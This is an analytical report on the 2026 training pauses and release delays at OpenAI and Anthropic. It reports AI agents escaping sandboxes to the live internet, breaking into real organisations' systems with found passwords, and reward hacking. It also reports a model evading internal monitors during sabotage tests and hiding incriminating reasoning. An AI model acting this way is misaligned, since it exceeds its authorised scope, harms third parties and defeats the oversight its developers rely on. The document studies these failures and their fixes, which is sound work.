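The attack probably explains why OpenAI stopped when it did, and doubts about alignment may explain why the largest run took longer to restart. OpenAI's requirements for each restart support this distinction. During the two-week pause, it responded directly to the attack by testing and strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring. It applied the strictest isolation to Astra and other cyber-related work because of Astra's abilities. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence of alignment, which it hoped to get from smaller training runs.

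OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Its announcement included no results from the smaller runs, so outsiders could not judge how good the evidence of alignment was. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

Reactions to the pause differed. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, described it as "safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards are enough without government supervision. The technology site tbreak quotes her alongside Mowshowitz, who was "very happy to see this" but said that the details and follow-through mattered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

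The favourable reading has some support, because OpenAI delayed its largest run, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and added monitoring that uses computing power that could have gone to research. Neff's objection is also reasonable, because the public learned of the RL pause from OpenAI itself, which had also chosen the conditions for ending it.

### What continued, and the release of Astra

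The August pause left most of OpenAI's business unaffected. It covered training, but customers kept using the models already on sale. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and the company was still preparing for much larger runs. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* reported that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

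OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning that it might be Critical. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company started with businesses so they could fix their own weaknesses. It gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The safety framework allowed the release if the safeguards were strong enough.

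OpenAI had some evidence that they were. In tests of whether users could trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could go after planted targets in the surrounding system instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on an attack it already knew about, and tests can easily miss new behaviour, as they did with the long-running model earlier in the year.

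Wider monitoring was one of the improvements that had allowed OpenAI to resume training, but the model it released, Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes avoid detection by OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI says the model did this mostly when instructed to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

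OpenAI was also still discovering what its models had done earlier in the year. On 11 August, it found that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June and opened some private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI informed the Australian government on 10 September, a week after Astra's release began. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data.

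### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model reached a public chatbot while training on a search task. The task used a stored copy of the web, and the model was not supposed to reach the live internet. It sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026).

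OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem about 15 minutes after the agent had reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later, despite the 30-minute rule OpenAI had introduced in August. When OpenAI investigated, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitoring had underestimated how serious those cases were.

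The harm was much smaller than July's, but OpenAI's response was broader. It stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI explained the decision in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

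Writing these assumptions down probably made it easier for OpenAI to stop. In May and June, staff had seen agents reach the internet and had to judge for themselves how much it mattered. In September, one such case contradicted the stated reason for considering the training safe, even though the agent had done nothing harmful with its access. This is some evidence for safety cases, though OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny by then. On 12 September, Altman had endorsed calls for a slowdown, and after two months of incidents any new escape would have been embarrassing.

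Some coverage connected the pause with different incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) noted that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. These disclosures may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the escape during training.

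*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report by Singh, dates that escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report dates it to 20 September. OpenAI's later post says that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September too. The 2 September date is therefore almost certainly an error.

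Those 11 days include the time between stopping the affected run and stopping everything else. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so that pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI decided never to resume training the affected model, although the training had correctly penalised the model's attempt to get around the restriction. In this report's terms, OpenAI withdrew that model and suspended the rest of the work. It planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures.

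### The failed test of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case because OpenAI held it back over test results, with no known incident outside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

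OpenAI had described the first Astra as much better than its predecessor in this respect, and had used that improvement to argue that Astra was ready for release. The decision on GPT-6.1 suggests that the same measure could also count against a model, even when this meant giving up a planned launch.

That makes it the best evidence from 2026 that OpenAI would stop without an accident forcing it to, but the evidence is limited. The company already had Astra on the market, and it had already paused because another model had gone beyond its instructions. Releasing a model with a similar weakness during that pause would have been hard to defend. The obvious condition for a later release would be passing the test the model failed.

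### Restarting without the internet

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to do more red-teaming, which means testing its systems by attacking them. It was less specific with the press, telling reporters that it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also told them that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

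OpenAI had teams of AI agents red-team the research environments by looking for ways out. After the Hugging Face attack, it had already reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, but it had kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut runs down.

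These findings cast doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest run because the new security requirements were in place, but a month later it discovered that many of the remaining connections were unsafe. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI did not find any way out that agents could easily use while hiding from the monitors. So the August safeguards were better than July's, but OpenAI had overestimated them.

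OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, but decided to train its frontier models without any internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. It based this decision partly on "the current state of alignment research", which amounts to admitting that it could not yet rely on the models to stay within set limits if they had access.

After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would apply "a Band-Aid" or find the root cause. Cutting off internet access is more than a quick patch, since it should also protect against weaknesses nobody has found yet. But it only limits what the models can reach and doesn't address why they keep trying to escape. If OpenAI restores access before making progress on that problem, it will again depend on containment and monitoring.

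The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they carried out earlier in 2026. The review found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two organisations had also investigated the Hugging Face attack.

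OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. Neither organization had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was therefore the source of the public evidence that it had met its own conditions when training restarted.

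## Why did Anthropic hold models back in 2026?

Anthropic stopped some of its testing and training in the summer of 2026 because its models had broken into other organisations' computers. It gave different reasons for its other delays that year. It said it kept Claude Mythos from the public because of what the model could do, and postponed training its next model because it wanted a higher standard of safety than it had. If that account is right, a developer can stop without first having an accident, but most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic.

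### Break-ins during tests

The July break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve something hidden there. Anthropic ran them with an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two left the tests connected to the internet, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models' instructions described the setting as simulated and offline. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke in through weaknesses such as poor passwords.

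Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its old test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either. OpenAI's incident, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, therefore led to the stop.

In October, Anthropic's stock market prospectus described four models that had reached real systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. It then changed system settings and opened an individual's personal data, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. In July, Anthropic had said it found no evidence that the three incidents it then knew of had exposed sensitive information.

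By 30 July, Anthropic had suspended every cyber evaluation that might reach the public internet. Outside evaluators paused testing of its pre-release models for several weeks, while its own staff paused only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings in which a model trains) for several weeks. Both pauses applied to pre-release models, so customers could keep using the models they already had.

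Better containment allowed Anthropic to resume testing. Anthropic built a classifier that checks whether a model is probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If it works as described, it would cut short the kind of session that previously went on for ten hours or more. Outside organisations that test models with reduced safeguards must now keep those models off the internet by default, check the isolation before they start, and monitor the models throughout.

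Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that the external tests had restarted by 31 August. Gizmodo read the same announcement as leaving the restart date open, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports that the pause was over.

Training was harder to fix, as it had been at OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" and two faults in the models. The faults were motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a conclusion that suits it, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

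Anthropic checked its training exercises and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including reward hacking (earning the reward by cheating instead of doing the task). The company rebuilt its training system and added a mechanism to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Dey reports that most of the paused exercises had resumed by the end of August, but some still needed human review or further changes.

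Dey considers this response narrower than OpenAI's, which had slowed much of its model development. That seems right, but whether the response was enough is less clear. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a badly configured network can't explain these actions. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. Only the changes to training address this kind of behaviour.

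### Withholding Mythos

In April, Anthropic had already announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. At about the same time, the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying this effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary.

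Restricted access is only as good as the controls on it. An unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic gave the public access to a model of this class on 9 June, when it released Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5. The dangerous ability was still there, but Anthropic had become more confident that it could control its use. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, stayed restricted, and when Anthropic updated both products on 9 November, it again gave Mythos only to vetted organisations.

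In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as the blog Tech Trenches quotes him. Two of those four months passed before the April announcement. The size of the loss is hard to check, because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic was and what its rivals would have done. A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales and some of its reputation for having the best model, but it can still use the model internally to help its researchers.

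A smaller precedent came in February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although rivals were launching models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision "painful". The delay for Mythos was different because Anthropic concluded that the ability was real, so general release had to wait for safeguards.

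### The delays announced in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes delays at three stages of a model's life cycle, plus a new waiting period. The largest delay was to pretraining of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about this delay, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He adds that the delay was not caused by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

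Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, have switched, and more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, are following. According to Mathur, the company has also fixed over 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It is improving its training data and environments, and it now assesses whether a major new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training.

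UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) draws on the notes to Amodei's essay, where he acknowledges that smaller-scale internal research continues in the meantime and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If pretraining starts in January, the finished model could therefore arrive less than six weeks late.

CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the release pause more narrowly, as covering some frontier models. The pause is meant to last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard.

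Anthropic's August risk report revealed that a gap in the company's classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. It may have contributed to the decision to hold back releases, although Amodei describes the decision as raising standards.

The same report had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also spent the summer dealing with the break-ins. Amodei says no incident directly triggered the November delays, and he may well be right, but they came after months of bad news about the company's safeguards. Incidents can lead to a stop indirectly, by changing what a company considers safe enough. These delays don't prove that a developer will stop when everything appears to be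 going well.

### A 14-day wait

The waiting period is a standing rule that will also apply to later models. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help make its successors more capable. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor, and to prevent a loop in which each model builds the next without human involvement.

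Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic has approved the model for internal use. Anthropic can also keep using the older models for capability research. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and suggests that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. He wants lawmakers to require a longer wait.

The rule probably sets Anthropic back by much less than two weeks of progress. If a new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor does, Anthropic would lose 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 days of work at the old pace during the 14-day wait. The loss would reach 14 days only if the new model alone doubled the speed of research.

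METR's findings suggest that single models have not had so large an effect. After a review inside the company from August to October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. That gain built up over several generations of models, so each presumably contributed less. The rule is easier for Anthropic to keep because the company loses little by following it. For the same reason, keeping the rule is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a delay that set it back much further.

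### Can outsiders check the delays?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches raises this first among several objections, noting that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its schedule and passing this off as restraint.

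Anthropic told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month, and a company that makes a false statement there takes a legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure also came five weeks before the essay, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. However, the prospectus mentioned protecting the weights and other intellectual property from theft, and the essay added alignment as a second main reason. Both reasons may be genuine, but protection from theft is also in Anthropic's commercial interest.

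Other commenters on LessWrong defended the announcement. One pointed to the transfer of researchers away from capability work, which sets the company back whatever its original schedule was. Another expected an employee to blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the delay as cover for racing ahead. Staff would notice if 100 colleagues had not moved, but they might find it harder to tell whether pretraining could have begun in November.

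An outside evaluator could compare the planned date with the actual one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. But the public may not learn what they find. When METR published its study of Anthropic's pace in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Anthropic also decides for itself when the delays end, either by starting pretraining or by approving its misuse classifiers. Tech Trenches makes the same criticism of the 14-day rule, since Amodei names nobody who will check that Anthropic follows it. The exemption makes checking even harder. For example, work that stops a model from cheating during training could make the model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic would decide whether it counted as safety or capabilities work.

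Amodei largely concedes the point about self-judgement. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and uses this to argue for legislation. His position is consistent, but until such legislation exists, Anthropic decides how long its delays last.

The most visible objection is that Anthropic kept releasing new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, on 9 November. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her reply removes the contradiction but sets a low standard, because a company can release new models every few weeks and still call its pace restrained.

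The November release of Fable 5.2 is consistent with the pretraining delay, because that model was already finished. The delayed model would reach customers months later, so any harm to Anthropic's product line will appear in 2027. The release also means that the pause on general releases either began after 9 November, and so was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it, or did not cover Fable 5.2.

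Anthropic could have made a stronger gesture. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* urged Anthropic to respond by releasing no new model at the Opus or Mythos level until the end of the year. He allowed an exception if OpenAI upgraded its top models or another rival caught up with Opus 5.5. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, so Anthropic might argue that the exception applied. Compliance would at least have been easy to check, because product releases are public.

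Amodei answered a broader version of these criticisms in 2025, when CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* asked him about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater". He said that people could verify some things now and that others would depend on the future. The same distinction applies to the 2026 delays. Outsiders can see that Anthropic restricted Mythos, and they will eventually see when the next model comes out, but they cannot see when it would have come out had Anthropic not held it back.

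### What would make Anthropic stop altogether

In his November essay, Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds about the third reason, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise goes further than the commitments to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* because it does not depend on what rivals do. It is also much vaguer, since it sets no threshold or test and makes no one responsible for deciding whether the belief has changed.

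A single accident would probably not change Amodei's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes him as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. On that view, an accident shows that somebody made a mistake, which the company can correct. Anthropic responded to the break-ins in this way, with a fix for the test environments and another for the training. The response was sensible, but the same reasoning could fit almost any accident that the company survived, because the failure of one method never proves that every other method would fail too.

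Repeated failure to fix a known problem would be better evidence. Anthropic had described both motivated reasoning and the willingness to do harm in earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and both appeared again in the break-ins. If such a problem persisted through several more generations despite training aimed at removing it, Anthropic would have grounds to doubt its methods. It could make a commitment that outsiders could check, such as promising to stop if the share of test runs with unsanctioned actions failed to fall over two generations, with the AI Security Institute running the same test each time. A bad result would be a good enough reason to stop because it would show that Anthropic doesn't know how to build safe AI, even though it wouldn't show that safe AI is impossible.

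The evidence may also become harder to obtain. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. But it says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance. Models also now score too high on Anthropic's best tests of automated research for the results to be informative, ai.rud.is notes.

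Anthropic might therefore become unable to tell whether a model is safe. Amodei's promise would not clearly apply, because being unsure whether AI can be built safely is different from believing that it can't. Under a safety case, however, that doubt would be a reason to stop.

Comparing itself with its rivals could also lead Anthropic to continue even if AI proved far more dangerous than expected. Defending the company on LessWrong, one commenter imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those figures, stopping alone would be a bad bet, even though continuing carries a 20% chance of disaster. If new evidence of danger lowered both figures by 30 percentage points, Anthropic would compare 50% with 30% and still continue. It would stop only if evidence showed that it was no safer than its rivals. Amodei's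 promise to stop suggests that he would not reason this way, though he might, given his insistence that authoritarian states must not build the most advanced AI first.

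## Do developers stop once they have reached their goal?

Amodei's promise to stop applies only if Anthropic's approach fails. A developer could also stop because it has succeeded and no longer needs the risky practice, but this rarely happened in 2026. How likely this is depends on the goal. A company can finish a test, but it can always lose a lead over its rivals, and it may never be able to tell whether it has fulfilled its mission.

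Once a company has learned from a test what a model can do, repeating the test adds risk and little information. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early for a similar reason, when the drug plainly works. But each new model needs new tests, so testing as a practice continues. Some tests also have no natural end. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so a developer waiting for success on them could wait indefinitely unless it limited the time or the number of attempts.

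When one piece of work ends, developers usually move the computers to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI was responding to a danger, but a finished project would free up computers in the same way.

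### Aspiration levels

Management researchers have long studied how success affects a company's willingness to take risks. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a company compares its results with an aspiration level and looks for improvements when it falls short. This level depends on the company's earlier aspirations, its earlier results and the results of comparable companies. Luo and Shinkle (2024) still use these three reference points.

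*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compares managers' behaviour with decision theory, which weighs the average and the spread of possible outcomes. It reports that managers were quite insensitive to estimates of probability, and that their decisions depended more on whether they were focusing on a critical performance target.

Later studies generally found that companies take fewer risks as their results rise above the aspiration level. There is less evidence for the other half of the theory, that companies below the level take more risks. *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry* (Audia and Greve, 2006) points out that most studies assumed the same relationship between results and risk-taking above and below the level. Companies far above the level may start taking more risks again because they can afford losses.

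Henrich Greve, who tested the theory on radio stations, used a simple rule for how a company learns from its own history. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, give a version equivalent to this:

A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

A is the aspiration, P is the result, and *a* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the company gives its old aspiration. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the first aspiration is 1, and results double from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The second aspiration is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the third is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the fourth is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.75.

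| Period | Result | Aspiration from own history | Result minus aspiration | Result minus that of rivals who keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 0 |

A company that looks only at its own history should therefore become increasingly satisfied and cautious. But if its rivals also double their results each period, a company that compares itself with them has no reason to be satisfied. According to a summary of this part of Greve's research by INSEAD (2020), the business school where he works, a firm with strong profits may still consider itself to be underperforming.

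The company's satisfaction also depends on continued growth. If it paused and its results stayed at 8, its aspiration would rise to about 5.4, then 6.7, then 7.3, and within a few periods results that once seemed excellent would seem normal.

Bromiley and Harris tested three models that combine a company's own history with comparisons to its rivals, using data on research spending, uncertainty about earnings, and misreported accounts. The model that averaged the two explained companies' behaviour worst. The model that treated them as separate influences explained it best, and was moderately better than the third. In the third model, a company below its industry's average aims for that average, and a company above it aims for 5% more than its own last result. If the two comparisons are separate, an AI developer can be pleased with its progress and worried about a rival at the same time.

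None of these three outcomes is close to a decision to suspend a dangerous AI model. But Bromiley and Harris also describe a study of railway accidents by Baum and Dahlin, who compared companies with their own past and with the rest of the industry. If safety counts as a result, the theory fits the stops of 2026 quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of what they considered acceptable, looked for fixes, and resumed when they were satisfied.

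On this view, a developer could also get used to accidents. Suppose it expects no incidents but has four every month. With *a* at 0.5, the number it considers normal would rise from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Anthropic's November delays are evidence against this, since the company said it had raised its standards, and it did so after a bad summer.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached one of its goals, an AI system that can do research at the level of an intern. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October 2025 Pachocki had predicted intern-level systems by September 2026 and systems that could do more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

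Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too, but a stricter judge might have waited longer before declaring success.

OpenAI did not stop when it reached the goal. In the same announcement, it repeated its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. It had set both targets at once, so it already had a higher goal when it reached the lower one. In Greve's rule, the aspiration rises only after the results do, which leaves a period of satisfaction in between. A company that schedules ever higher targets in advance may skip that period.

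Researchers then used the agents more. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily computing use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the 90th percentile, it rose from $11,000 in September to $23,000 in October. Some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

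OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests that success had made the agents harder to give up. OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A company that considers stopping a practice only after it has proved its worth will find it harder to stop.

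OpenAI has said it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and that it doesn't necessarily want to pursue rapid AI self-improvement. It ties these limits to danger, not to reaching a research target. Recorded effort on safety and alignment did rise by 77% between January and September, but OpenAI says this growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

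In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop if another developer was about to succeed. The Charter's goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that goal.

OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

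Under this stop-and-assist clause, a rival's success can count as OpenAI's own, which avoids the problem of comparison with rivals. But OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values, caution and chances of success, and would have a strong interest in judging them unfavourably. The clause also gives OpenAI no reason to stop if the leading project is careless. It works best when one project is clearly ahead. If several companies are only months apart, all of them might reach a better-than-even chance of success at about the same time, and OpenAI could argue that nobody had come close before it did.

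The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had by then published newer principles without the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. Altman comes closest when he writes that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. That could involve a pause, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

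In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he does not explain why his essay leaves out the clause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally revoked the promise, though outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely". Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version dropped almost everything except the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The goal therefore became vaguer, whereas an aspiration level would have risen. It is hard to say when a company would have achieved such a goal, so it provides no natural stopping point.

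### What a lead makes affordable

A developer with a lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers' leads over each other are so short. He adds that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a six-month one. One of the two commitments to delay in Anthropic's policy applies only while the company has a significant lead.

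Giving up some of the lead is worthwhile only if the developer can use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

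However, a developer must first compete to gain a lead. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that a company could still set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the example is less powerful from behind. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger if a company needs to pause repeatedly. Two six-week delays would use up almost all of a three-month lead, and the company would have to race again to build enough of a lead for another.

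Being ahead also doesn't give a developer a reason to stop. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. Neither reason concerned whether Anthropic had achieved enough.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders reject the idea of a race with a "sole winner". If nobody can win, no company can relax after a victory. They propose capability limits that would change as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Pachocki similarly wants developers to agree on a ceiling that they would not pass until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Unlike an aspiration level, this ceiling would not rise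 with better results, but so far it is only a proposal.

### Retiring GPT-4o

Developers stop offering a model once they have a better one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o that April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had become attached to the model's people-pleasing style.

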